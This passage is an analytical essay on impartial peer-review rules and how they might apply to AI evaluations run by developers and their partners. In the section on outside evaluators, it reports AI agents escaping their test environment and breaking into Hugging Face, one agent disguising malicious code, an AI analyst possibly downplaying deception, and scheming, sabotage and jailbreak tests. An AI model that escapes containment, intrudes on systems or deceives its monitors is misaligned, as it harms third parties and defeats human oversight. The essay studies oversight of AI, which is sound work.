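Mattei and colleagues proposed PeerNomination, a rule that needs no clusters. If k of the n agents can win, each reviewer nominates a fraction k/n of the m agents they review. An agent wins if at least half of their reviewers nominate them.

With 130 agents, 30 places and nine reviews each, a reviewer has 30/130 × 9 = 2.08 nominations. The reviewer nominates the top two agents on their list for certain and the third with probability 0.08. An agent needs five nominations out of nine to win.

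The rule is impartial because each agent's result depends only on that agent's reviewers. Nobody competes for a limited number of places, so marking down a rival achieves nothing. But the number of winners can vary. In the example, it averages slightly more than 27 even if every reviewer is accurate. Raising the number of nominations by 0.13 brings the average close to 30. The organisers must choose this adjustment before they see the reviews. If they changed it afterwards to get exactly 30 winners, an agent could gain by making the others fail.

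When reviewers disagree, the number of winners can be far from the target. Suppose three agents review one another for one place, and each is ranked first by a different reviewer. Each agent then wins independently with probability 2/3, so all three win 30 per cent of the time and nobody wins 4 per cent of the time.

For 120 agents, 25 places and eight accurate reviews each, Mattei and colleagues calculate that PeerNomination can select about 80 per cent of the true top 25 while accepting almost nobody else. They also ran simulations with noisy reviews and compared the results with a Borda count of the same reviews, which isn't impartial. PeerNomination was more accurate than Exact Dollar Partition in most settings, but less accurate with five reviews. With nine reviews, it came close to the Borda count. PeerNomination usually selected less than one agent too many on average, so its advantage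 did not come from accepting a much larger group.

### Authors with several papers

At a conference, a reviewer may have submitted several papers and may share authorship of them with other reviewers. *On Strategyproof Conference Peer Review* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) represents these ties with a conflict graph, which links each reviewer to every paper they have a conflict with. It requires that no reviewer be able to change the position of any of those papers in the ranking. This would stop a professor from helping a former student by marking down the student's rivals, which conflict-of-interest exclusion alone does not prevent.

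Their method, divide-and-rank, meets the requirement if the conflict graph can be split into two parts of suitable size with no links between them:

1. Find the graph's connected components. If A and B wrote one paper and B and C wrote another, all three authors and both papers belong to the same component.
2. Put each component into one of two groups, so that both have enough reviewers for the other's papers.
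3. Let each group review and rank only the other group's papers.
4. Interleave the two rankings, using places reserved for each group in advance.

Reviewers never influence the ranking of their own group, which contains every paper they have a conflict with. The fixed interleaving ignores differences in quality between the groups, but this causes little error if the groups are equally good. For 911 papers split evenly, a paper in the middle of the true ranking would typically move by about 15 places. The error could be larger in practice, because a component may consist of collaborators from a few unusually strong or weak laboratories.

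Divide-and-rank satisfies group unanimity. If every reviewer ranks the papers they read from one set above the other papers they read, the final ranking must do the same for any two papers, one from each group, that some reviewer has compared. Most conferences cannot guarantee pairwise unanimity, which requires the final ranking to follow every unanimous comparison of two papers. Even without impartiality, reviewers who read different papers may unanimously put A above B, B above C, and C above A. Xu and colleagues show that to rule out such cycles, any two reviewers with the same workload would have to read exactly the same papers or share at most one. With 489 papers and six per reviewer, there could be at most 97 different sets of papers to assign.

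When every reviewer reads every paper, no rule can satisfy pairwise unanimity and also ensure that each reviewer has at least one paper whose position they cannot change. Xu and colleagues suspect that group unanimity is also impossible whenever shared reviewers link all the papers, but they prove this only for a simple example.

### How far can a conference be split?

The 2017 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) received 489 papers from 1,417 authors. Xu and colleagues treated all the authors as reviewers and counted only authorship as a conflict. The graph had 253 components, and the largest contained 27 per cent of the papers. Splitting the conference was therefore possible, but people who work on the same subject may all be in that component and unable to review one another. Removing the authors with the most papers from the pool of reviewers breaks it up quickly:

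| Authors removed as reviewers | Papers in the largest component | Authors in the largest component |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 133 | 371 |
| 10 | 110 | 304 |
| 20 | 74 | 205 |
| 50 | 18 | 55 |
| 100 | 8 | 28 |

Fifty authors are only 3.5 per cent of the total, but those with the most papers may be among the most experienced reviewers. The real graph would also be harder to split, because conferences usually recognise other conflicts, such as working at the same institution.

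To estimate the loss of expertise, Xu and colleagues used the 911 papers submitted to ICLR in 2018. They scored how closely each paper's text matched each reviewer's publications, then assigned reviewers to maximise the average score. The average was 0.0880 without a partition and 0.0782 with one, a fall of 11 per cent. Splitting the conference at random gave almost the same result, 0.0779. The loss therefore seems to come from halving the choice of reviewers rather than from separating papers from reviewers connected to them. A text match is only a rough measure of expertise, so the reviews would not necessarily be 11 per cent worse.

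### Telescope time at ALMA

ALMA, an array of radio telescopes in Chile, has had applicants review most of its proposals since 2021. Each team names one member to rank ten other proposals. *Analysis of the ALMA Cycle 8 Distributed Peer Review Process* (Donovan Meyer, Corvillón and colleagues, 2022) describes the first main round, in which 1,016 people reviewed 1,497 proposals.

Before assigning the proposals, software checked for conflicts by looking for people who were on both teams, lead applicants who were working together on another proposal in the same round, and colleagues at the same institution. Reviewers then declared 251 more conflicts among 14,970 assignments, or 1.7 per cent, and ALMA accepted 192 of them.

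These checks are meant to exclude conflicts of interest, but ALMA's method of combining the rankings is not impartial. In 2021 it averaged each proposal's ten ranks. The current round discards each proposal's worst rank before averaging, according to ALMA's *Overview of Distributed Peer Review*. This limits the damage from a dishonest reviewer without preventing it. Suppose a proposal's honest ranks are 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5 and 7. Without the 7, they average 3.0. If a reviewer who ranked it second ranks it tenth instead, ALMA discards the 10 but counts the 7, and the average worsens to 3.6. If ALMA discarded nothing, the average would worsen from 3.4 to 4.2.

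A large competition also limits how much a reviewer can gain by ranking dishonestly. At ALMA in 2021, a false ranking could move a reviewer's own proposal past at most ten of 1,497 proposals, or 0.7 per cent of the field, compared with 5 per cent in the NSF pilot. Someone who reviews on behalf of several proposals ranks ten others for each, and so has more influence. ALMA now lets each person review on behalf of at most three proposals, and can disqualify those proposals if the reviewer behaves unethically.

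Such behaviour would be hard to recognise because a dishonest last-place rank would look like ordinary disagreement. ALMA reports that about 26 per cent of proposals received both the best and the worst possible rank from different reviewers. In 2021, the ranks given to a typical proposal had a standard deviation of 2.6, compared with 2.9 for simulated reviewers who ranked at random and 1.1 for simulated perfect reviewers.

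In a comparison of more than 20,000 proposals from thirteen rounds, published in June 2026, the new system's rankings followed broadly the same statistical patterns as those from ALMA's earlier panels. Before they met, panel members disagreed almost as much as reviewers do under the new system. But the comparison was not designed to detect strategic ranking, and ALMA began hiding applicants' names from reviewers when it changed systems. ALMA has since raised the limit for proposals reviewed this way from 25 to 50 hours on its main array. The latest round, Cycle 13, attracted a record 1,843 proposals, including some that are too large for this kind of review.

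### Strategic conflict declarations

Divide-and-rank takes the conflict graph as given, but authors and reviewers supply some of the information in it. If a declared conflict prevents two people from reviewing each other, an author can declare one to exclude a likely critic, which takes much less effort than inviting the critic to co-author a paper. One user of a conference's matching system had declared 35 conflict domains, each of which normally covers everybody at an institution. This does not prove bad faith, since somebody who has moved often or belongs to large collaborations might have an honest reason for a long list. But if all these conflicts entered the graph, they could connect many components that would otherwise be separate.

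Organisers can ask for reasons and check them. ALMA requires a short justification, and in 2021 it refused 59 of the 251 declarations, typically because the reviewer lacked expertise, worked on similar but non-competing science, or had only guessed who the applicants were. Donovan Meyer and colleagues found that reviewers did not tend to rank these 59 proposals especially high or low, so there is no sign that reviewers were trying to avoid particularly strong or weak proposals. This evidence is limited because the sample is small and the accepted declarations could not be checked in the same way.

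ALMA also lets reviewers list people with whom they have a conflict. According to ALMA, the list determines which proposals a reviewer receives, but not who reviews that reviewer's own proposal. This makes the list less useful for excluding a critic, although a reviewer might still use it to avoid some assignments and make others more likely.

### Trading favours

An impartial rule stops agents from improving their own chances through their reviews, but two agents can still agree to help each other. Suppose that A and B review each other under PeerNomination, that each has nine reviewers, and that an honest reviewer would nominate either of them half of the time. Each then has a 50 per cent chance of winning. If they agree to nominate each other, each needs only four of the other eight nominations, and the chance rises to 64 per cent. Neither loses anything by agreeing, because under an impartial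 rule nominating the other doesn't reduce an agent's own chance of winning.

Some researchers have made such deals. If the organisers know or suspect who is working together, they can stop them from reviewing one another. Aziz and colleagues suggest putting them in the same cluster, where none of them can affect another's chance of success. Under divide-and-rank, recording the relationship as a conflict has the same effect, but each added conflict makes the conference harder to split.

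Neither remedy works against friendships that the organisers don't know about. Assigning reviewers at random makes secret deals less useful, since two particular people in a group of 130 would review each other in only about one in 200 assignments. If the organisers choose reviewers from the 20 specialists in a subject, the two would do so roughly a fifth of the time. But random assignment loses far more expertise than a partition does. In the ICLR data from 2018, the average match score between a reviewer and a randomly chosen paper was about 0.03, roughly a third of what the best assignment achieved.

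## Where do stakes enter the evaluation of AI systems?

A conference or funding agency assigns its reviewers and can reassign them if two of them seem too close to each other. No equivalent body assigns evaluators for AI systems, and the company that develops a system usually decides who may test it with internal access, what those testers see, and what they can publish.

An evaluation tests what an AI system can do, such as writing software, or how it behaves, such as whether it helps a user who is planning a crime. Bad results can delay a launch, oblige the developer to add safeguards, or put off customers, so a developer that tests its own system has a stake in the results. An outside evaluator invited by the developer is in a similar position to the Gujarat auditors, whose clients chose them.

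### Developers judging their own systems

In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published an index of how much of its research and development Claude carries out. This matters because systems that could build their own successors might improve faster than people can supervise them. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude "led" 26 per cent of the work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The index uses a scale devised by the research organisation Epoch AI, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3 the AI does large portions of a task under close direction. At AL4, the level that counts as leading, it does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

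IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes how Anthropic arrived at the figure:

1. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July 2026, including messages on the office chat service Slack.
2. It organised them into 542 categories at several levels of detail, 378 of them at the finest level.
3. Claude investigated how staff did these tasks and how much AI contributed.
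4. A separate Claude model assigned each a level on the scale.

Anthropic chose the records for the study, which used its own product as subject, researcher and judge. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work is risky and that there is no standard method.

The headline figure depends on how the judge separates "large portions" of a task from "most" of it. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above and 26 per cent at AL4, which leaves at least 64 per cent at AL3, so a judge who drew the line slightly differently could change the 26 per cent substantially. It is also unclear in which direction Anthropic's stake would push the figure. A high figure makes Claude look capable and supports the chief executive's call for the industry to slow down together, which Anthropic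 repeats in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. A low figure would make the company look further from losing control of its technology. Readers therefore can't correct for the bias by adjusting the figure in one direction.

Anthropic also published figures on supervision. Mint reports that an automatic monitor checked more than a billion decisions by AI agents in August and blocked about one in 47,000, or roughly 21,000 in all. An outsider can't tell from this rate alone whether the agents rarely misbehave or the monitor rarely detects it when they do.

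*When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, finds that public evidence about the automation of AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by AI companies.

### Thresholds that developers set for themselves

Developers also name danger levels in advance and then decide whether their models have reached them. Anthropic discusses these levels in its Risk Reports and has asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, to review the reports.

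The reviews have criticized some of Anthropic's reasoning. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers the February 2026 report, METR objected that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers from surveys like the one Anthropic relied on. METR also thought the argument overlooked the possibility that AI might speed up research substantially well before it could do all of it. The review covered models up to Claude Opus 4.6 but not the more capable Claude Mythos Preview, because Anthropic's report made no claims about that model.

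In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic's August report that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR was more definite, writing that by her reading Anthropic's "dramatic acceleration" threshold "has already been crossed" (quoted in thezvi, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

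These disagreements don't show that Anthropic skewed its judgement in its own favour. People can honestly disagree about what counts as "dramatic", and an evaluator whose reputation depends on spotting danger may be biased towards finding it. But a stake can influence judgement most easily when thresholds are vague, because nobody can prove that a convenient reading is insincere.

A numerical limit would leave less room for discretion. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Each developer would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic by publishing the company's own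 loss curve, but warned that basing a limit on loss has drawbacks. Pretraining loss doesn't reflect the second stage of training, which teaches a model to solve problems and write code, so a developer could respect the limit and still make its models more capable. Each developer would also apply the limits to itself and judge whether its own monitoring was good enough to proceed.

### Outside evaluators who need an invitation

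The best-documented outside investigation so far concerns an incident at OpenAI. In July 2026, AI agents that the company was testing for hacking skills escaped their isolated environment and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI invited two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, to investigate.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of its engagement with OpenAI. METR took no fee, in line with its standard policy, but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis. OpenAI decided which dates the investigators could examine. The scope excluded OpenAI's own inquiry, its planned remedies and a later break-in to its infrastructure. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report except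 METR's description of the scope and terms of the engagement.

OpenAI also supplied the evidence. It first gave METR about 285 transcripts of agents at work, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR pointed out that these were incomplete, and OpenAI provided a broader set of 1,196. METR then tried to trace 100 random messages between agents to the transcripts, and concluded that the agents in its data accounted for well over 95 per cent of the relevant messages. It had to rely on OpenAI's assurance that nobody had redacted the transcripts, though it noticed no sign of redaction.

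METR's team planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, because OpenAI invited them back twice. Nine OpenAI researchers also answered questions at some length. This suggests that OpenAI was not intent on hiding the facts. But METR's private report quoted the agents' reasoning more than 100 times, and OpenAI allowed 30 of these quotations in the public version. OpenAI also removed some context about how it had trained and used the main model involved.

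METR's work depends on good relations with AI companies, and it worried that a harsh report might discourage them from inviting investigators in future. It writes that these considerations affected judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, but that it stands by its substantive conclusions. This is a rare first-hand account of how dependence on access can influence an evaluator who receives no fee. OpenAI's comments led to edits of structure, emphasis and tone as well as corrections, but readers can't tell how much the text changed because only the people involved know what the earlier drafts looked like.

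OpenAI published its own account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on the same day. METR's work informed the report, but METR didn't see it before publication and had no mandate to check its claims.

A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* blamed OpenAI, not METR, for demanding restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted legislation to compel access after serious incidents, similar to the access the US National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates plane crashes. METR has also asked for more access. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists what METR thinks a thorough inquiry needs, including the ability to run the models involved, reproduce their behaviour and search their training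 data. Without these, investigators can establish what happened but will struggle to explain why training produced a model that would do it.

### How much the terms vary

METR's terms have differed a good deal from one project to the next, even within a few months:

| Project in 2026 | What the evaluators could use | What the developer could keep from the public | How readers would know |
|---|---|---|---|
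| Pilot review of OpenAI's monitoring of its agents | internal code, documents, some technical staff | everything beyond a broad summary, and sensitive details within it | they wouldn't |
| Hugging Face incident | about 1,300 transcripts, the agents' messages, nine researchers | any non-public information | a summary statement, and notes in wording agreed with OpenAI |
| Review of Anthropic's section on misalignment | Anthropic's internal Risk Report | any part of the review, or all of it | a statement that Anthropic had removed nothing |
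| Assessment of how far AI speeds up research at Anthropic | extensive non-public data | any non-public information | a statement, and a table of the evidence left out |

The pilot in the first row had the strictest terms. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood each sent one researcher, and that OpenAI's staff accompanied them on site. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a summary. The evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed, but they said they expected more openness in future. OpenAI told them it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

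The right to block publication altogether, shown in the third row, did no visible harm. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, state that Anthropic's feedback led only to minor changes and that their conclusions stayed the same. But when a developer has a veto, readers see only the reviews it allowed, so they can't tell from any one review whether it blocked others.

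Anthropic gave up this right for its closest evaluators in October 2026. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, six METR employees received company computers, office space and access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can publish without prior approval, though Anthropic may remove limited kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and some details of how its models are built. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, relaying a report by TechCrunch, adds that METR can say what kind of material Anthropic removed and whether it considers the removal justified.

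METR is so far the only evaluator on these terms. Evaluators at the middle level see less than METR but can also publish freely. Groups at the lowest level, such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish them.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the project in the last row of the table, came out three weeks after this announcement. Its terms let Anthropic redact any non-public information, which covers much more than the announced categories. METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them. Anthropic said the material could help other developers move faster. This is a plausible safety reason and also an ordinary commercial one, and outsiders cannot tell the two apart.

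One published conclusion was that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. thezvi complains that Anthropic redacted the analysis of what might slow this down. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers must trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty. Because METR has the right to disclose redactions, readers can at least learn how much they are taking on trust.

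### Rivals judging rivals

In June and July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's publicly available models. Each had a stake in making the other look worse, but each also knew that the other was testing its models in return. That knowledge might encourage them to test fairly, or to go easy on each other like reviewers who agree to trade favours.

Each company gave the other access to its models through its public API and relaxed some external safety filters that would have interfered with the tests. They exchanged results before publishing to avoid misunderstandings. Each released a report on the other's models on the same day in August.

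*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports Anthropic's half of the exercise. A version of Claude played users and built fictional situations, and the researchers compared how four OpenAI models and two Claude models responded. They found that OpenAI's o3 behaved as well as Anthropic's own models or better. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with clearly harmful requests. Every model except o3 showed some sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement with the user. The opening summary groups o4-mini with o3, but a later passage groups it with the models that did worse on many measures.

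OpenAI (2025) found that the Claude models were good at obeying a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them. They were less resistant than o3 and o4-mini to jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting past a model's safety training. On questions designed to provoke false statements, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70 per cent of the time, while o3 and o4-mini answered more often and made more things up. o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 had the lowest overall rates of scheming in tests for it.

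Neither report reads like an attempt to sabotage a rival. Anthropic's praise of o3 is credible because it went against the company's interest. Its criticism of GPT-4.1 needs more support, but OpenAI said that Anthropic's findings generally matched problems it was already working on. Agreeing was fairly low-risk for OpenAI by then, because it had just launched GPT-5 and could attribute the faults largely to older models.

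Each company's familiarity with its own models may have distorted the comparison more than rivalry did. Anthropic used software built for Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors with it in about 6 per cent of transcripts. The Claude models succeeded far more often in a test of covert sabotage, but Bowman and colleagues attribute most of the difference to technical problems of this kind. The choice of test cases could also favour the other company's models. OpenAI reused prompts that its testers had devised to defeat OpenAI's own models, so it was not surprised that Claude resisted them better. Anthropic had likewise designed its blackmail scenarios around Claude's known weaknesses. Both companies warned against exact comparisons. Bowman and colleagues expect such exercises to remain a small part of safety testing because they take so much coordination, and they think publishing the tests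 for anyone to use would often work better.

### When the judge is an AI model

Human evaluators can't read thousands of long transcripts, so they increasingly leave the marking to AI models. This may create a new kind of stake, because a model might favour its own output, or that of models from the same developer, even if nobody intended it to. Researchers call this self-preference.

To guard against self-preference, Bowman and colleagues had Claude Opus 4 score the conversations without telling it which model had produced them, though in rare cases a model named itself. Hiding the name prevents open favouritism, but a judge could still prefer a familiar style or share the blind spots of a model with similar training. The good scores for o3 are only partly reassuring, because another judge might have put it further ahead. To measure self-preference, researchers would need people and models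 from several developers to score the same conversations, then check whether each model rates its own family higher than the other judges do.

Automatic grading can also go wrong for more mundane reasons. In one of OpenAI's jailbreak tests, the Claude models appeared to do worse than OpenAI's own o3 because of mistakes by the automatic grader. After OpenAI corrected for those mistakes, the models were level.

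The Hugging Face investigation is a more worrying example. METR relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the transcripts, although about 5 per cent of the agents involved also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest ran on another OpenAI model. The GPT-5.6 Sol analysts often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. When one agent submitted malicious code with an innocent-looking description, the analyst did not plainly call this deceptive. A follow-up analyst suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound too concerning, since other agents had approved it.

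METR had no specific evidence that either model understated the deception on purpose, but said it could not rule out lying in the analysis. The example also doesn't prove self-preference, because METR didn't run the same analysis with another company's model, which might have understated the deception just as much. It still raises a concern about Anthropic's index, because the second Claude model there was separate from the first but not meaningfully neutral.

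### Pledges of independence

In September 2026, Anthropic promised to bring in outside evaluators, and OpenAI has made a similar promise. That same month, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, pledging to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. NDTV Profit reported at the time that the accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable.

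Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. The ban on equity is easy to check, but operational independence is harder to define when an evaluator works in the developer's offices and on its computers, with access that only the developer can provide.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking supervision, in which regulators station inspectors permanently inside the largest banks. The access is comparable, but a bank can't choose its inspectors or send them away, whereas Anthropic selected METR and wrote the tiers that determine what each evaluator sees. Anthropic plans to have several organisations monitor figures such as its automation index. That would address the problem of Claude rating Claude, provided that the evaluators can draw their own sample of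 tasks rather than only check the calculations.

### The developers' case for testing themselves

Developers have good reasons to do much of the testing themselves, since they know their models best and can see material they withhold from others. In the 2025 exercise, Bowman and colleagues couldn't use any test that required a model's private reasoning text, and their software wasn't compatible with OpenAI's flagship reasoning model, o3-pro.

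Outside review is also slow. On 5 November, METR published its verdict on Anthropic's models of 15 July, nearly four months earlier. A company that had to wait that long before each decision would either delay its releases or ignore the review, and some faults need fixing before an outsider could find them.

The third concern is security. Anthropic says that some of the relevant information could help malicious actors and some, such as training details, is commercially sensitive. CNA reports that AI companies fear evaluators could carry secrets to competitors. The fear is plausible, since METR has worked inside both OpenAI and Anthropic.

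These are strong arguments for developers to test their own models, but weaker ones for letting them make the final judgment. Developers are partly responsible for the lack of access, and OpenAI's second delivery of transcripts showed how quickly they can fix it. Speed matters most before a launch and much less for an annual audit or an inquiry into an accident. Secrecy is a reason to keep some evidence from the public, but not a reason to let the developer choose who sees it in private.

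## Could impartial rules govern evaluations run by AI developers or their partners?

An impartial rule can work well when each AI system gets a separate verdict, such as safe or unsafe to release. It works much less well when developers' judgements of one another must produce a single winner or a ranking. In both cases, developers may still control what the evaluators see.

These conclusions are mostly inferences from theorems about prizes, grants and committees, because little published work applies those theorems to AI evaluation. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) contains the nearest proposal, and uses social choice theory to study how society could control AI development. It proposes that stakeholders, including the general public, agree early on the tests and thresholds that would justify deploying a system. Stakeholders may later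 have to decide together whether the system has met them. In the paper's formal model, the developer is not a stakeholder, because it already decides how the system works. The paper does not cover audits, which it treats as a matter for higher-level governance.

### Pass-or-fail verdicts

Suppose five developers, A to E, judge whether each of their five models is safe enough to release. A model passes if at least three of the four developers who didn't build it approve it. The rule is impartial because A's opinion of its own model doesn't count, and A's opinions of the other models affect only the verdicts on those models. The rule also passes any model that all four other developers approve and fails any model that nobody approves.

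Holzman and Moulin proved that no impartial rule can meet the two equivalent requirements when there is exactly one prize. Neither their theorem nor that of Alon and colleagues, which requires a fixed number of winners, applies here, because any number of models can pass. PeerNomination uses the same principle in peer review. The varying number of winners is inconvenient for a conference with limited space, but a regulator has no reason to require a fixed number of models to pass.

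The rule stays impartial only if the pass mark doesn't depend on the other results. Suppose the developers give marks, and a model passes if its average is at least the average for all five models. B's model averages 7 and the other four each average 6, so the pass mark is 6.2 and A's model fails. If A lowers its mark for B's model by four points, that model's average falls to 6, the pass mark falls to 6 and A's model passes.

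Somebody also has to set the pass mark. For numerical thresholds, Bachmann and colleagues suggest median-based methods, which limit the influence of extreme proposals. If five people propose to cap harmful answers at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 per cent, the median is 3 per cent, and it would still be 3 if the last person proposed 100. But the median is not impartial. Suppose the person who proposed 1 per cent works for a developer whose model gives harmful answers 3.5 per cent of the time. That person could raise the median to 4 per cent by proposing 10 instead, and the model would pass. Developers should therefore have no vote on the limit for their own models.

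Excluding evaluators who have ties to the developer creates another loophole. If two of a model's four neutral evaluators approve it and the rule requires a majority, the model fails. If its developer then forms a tie with one of the two critics, the rule excludes that critic and the model passes by two votes to one. Requiring a fixed number of approvals closes the loophole, because a new tie can remove an approval but never add one. However, a developer with ties to many evaluators may then be unable to get enough approvals, no matter how safe its model is.

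### Contracts and leaderboards

The theorems do apply when a government wants to buy one system. If each of the five developers nominates a rival's model, no impartial rule can guarantee both that a model nominated by all the other developers wins and that a model with no nominations loses. An impartial lottery that treats the developers alike and never chooses a model without a nomination gives a unanimous favourite at most a four in five chance of winning. A procurement office would find it hard to defend a rule under which the favourite loses at least one time in five. It could avoid the lottery by splitting the contract when the result is close, or by awarding nothing unless one model has an absolute majority.

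A leaderboard is even harder to make impartial because every place must be filled. Ignoring what developers say about their own models is not enough, because a developer can still get ahead of a close rival by supporting a weaker model.

Impartial rules for ranking five agents exist, but the known ones use so little of what the agents report that they would produce poor leaderboards. The practical alternative is to count only the votes of evaluators who have no model on the leaderboard. Developers then can't affect their own places by voting, but the ranking no longer uses what they know about one another's models.

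### Five developers and an investment

Fujiwara-Greve and colleagues require less than impartiality, so their rules would still allow developers to judge one another. Their extended plurality rule meets both of their accountability requirements and respects unanimity among neutral evaluators if more than half of the evaluators are neutral towards each pair of candidates. They don't discuss AI, but this condition is easy to apply to the five developers.

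If each developer has a tie only to its own model, three of the five are neutral towards any pair, which is just enough. Suppose A then invests in B. For the models of B and C, the rule now has to exclude A as well as B and C themselves, so only D and E are neutral. Institutes with no ties to any developer can restore the majority, but one is not enough:

| Situation | Evaluators | Neutral towards B and C | Needed |
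|---|---|---|---|
| no investment | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| A invests in B | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| A invests in B, one institute joins | 6 | 3 | 4 |
| A invests in B, two institutes join | 7 | 4 | 4 |

In general, the neutral evaluators must outnumber those with a tie to either candidate. If D also invests in C, only E is neutral towards B and C, and the panel needs four institutes.

The plurality rule can work even when this condition is not met. After A's investment, C, D and E are still neutral towards B. If all three put B's model first, it wins with three of the five points. The rule can fail once C also invests in B. D and E may then put B's model first while A, B and C all choose D's, which wins by three points to two even though every evaluator neutral towards B prefers B's model. Organisers who can guarantee only two neutral developers for each pair cannot solve this by changing the rule, because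 no rule satisfies both unanimity among neutral evaluators and the no-power-game property under every pattern of ties that this guarantee allows.

The institutes can also provide an evaluator who is neutral towards every model, which the five developers cannot. According to Okumura's results, no impartial rule can satisfy pairwise unanimity here without a neutral evaluator, and a rule that also satisfied independence would make a single institute a dictator. If independence is not required, two or more institutes could share the decision under the Borda rule.

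This depends on what counts as a tie. METR relies on developers for access, and it has accepted free use of OpenAI's models. If a register counted such dependence as a tie, and both institutes in the example depended on A, only three of the seven evaluators would be neutral towards A and B.

### Where the assumptions fail

A developer may gain customers when a rival's model fails, so it may care about the verdicts on other models as well as its own. Under the pass-or-fail rule above, any two developers can block a third. The organisers could record competition as a hostile tie, since Fujiwara-Greve and colleagues allow verifiable rivalries in the interest structure. But if all five developers compete with one another, none could judge another's model, and the panel would consist entirely of outsiders.

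There is little evidence about how often developers would abuse such a vote. OpenAI and Anthropic did not obviously sabotage each other when they exchanged safety tests in 2025, but neither needed the other's approval to release a model. In the art exhibition experiment, reviewers gave lower scores to direct competitors when they had to share a reward, and a vote on who may sell a product would give developers a similar motive.

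Control over evidence is a more basic problem. An impartial rule stops developer i's report xᵢ from changing its own chance of passing, pᵢ, but the other evaluators' reports x₋ᵢ still matter. In an AI evaluation, those reports depend on the evidence eᵢ that the developer supplies, so its chance of passing is really

pᵢ(xᵢ, x₋ᵢ(eᵢ)).

A rule can ignore xᵢ and still let the developer influence the result through eᵢ. In the Hugging Face investigation, a voting rule would have treated a verdict based on OpenAI's first selection of transcripts the same as one based on the broader set OpenAI provided later.

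Secret ties can also make the count of neutral evaluators wrong. In the example with seven evaluators, a private promise of work to one institute would reduce the true number from four to three without anyone noticing.

Developers often invite only one partner, so there is only one report to count. If the partner's dependence on the developer qualifies as a tie, interest exclusion discards that report, and otherwise the report alone decides the outcome. Adding evaluators is difficult when few have the necessary skills and access. A second institute might be more neutral than METR but know much less without METR's level of access.

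### Votes among AI models

AI models are easier to use as evaluators than institutes are, and some researchers already have models judge one another. Cembrano and colleagues give this as a reason to study impartial selection. They cite proposals to combine the answers of several language models by majority vote and to destroy AI entities that other AI entities judge to be misaligned with human ethics. They call it naive to expect an AI to report honestly on others when doing so could endanger itself, and they compare such an AI to an Athenian who feared ostracism.

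Their rules select at most a fixed number of agents. An overseer who wants to remove every misaligned model and no others must instead pass or fail each model. Ignoring each model's report about itself would then make the vote impartial, and the limit of one half on lotteries for a single winner would not apply.

Existing schemes mostly produce rankings. In *LLMs Judge Themselves* (2025), models rank anonymous answers that include their own. *Decentralized Arena* (2025) does not let models judge themselves and adds new models to the ranking one at a time. To find a new model's rough place, it compares the model with one in the middle of the list, using all the others as judges. This is not impartial, because a judge just below the middle can push a strong newcomer into the lower half, where the newcomer may end up behind the judge, or help it into the upper half, where it will be ahead.

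In *Agents-as-Peers*, Margalit, Avram and colleagues (2026) had 12 language models write 420 questions, answer them all and score one another's answers. The ranking leaves out self-ratings, but the researchers point out that a model's scores for its competitors can still affect its own place. They suggest partition mechanisms or peer prediction if developers begin to train models to do well on such leaderboards. For now, they regard the models as evaluators following a prompt, not as strategic competitors.

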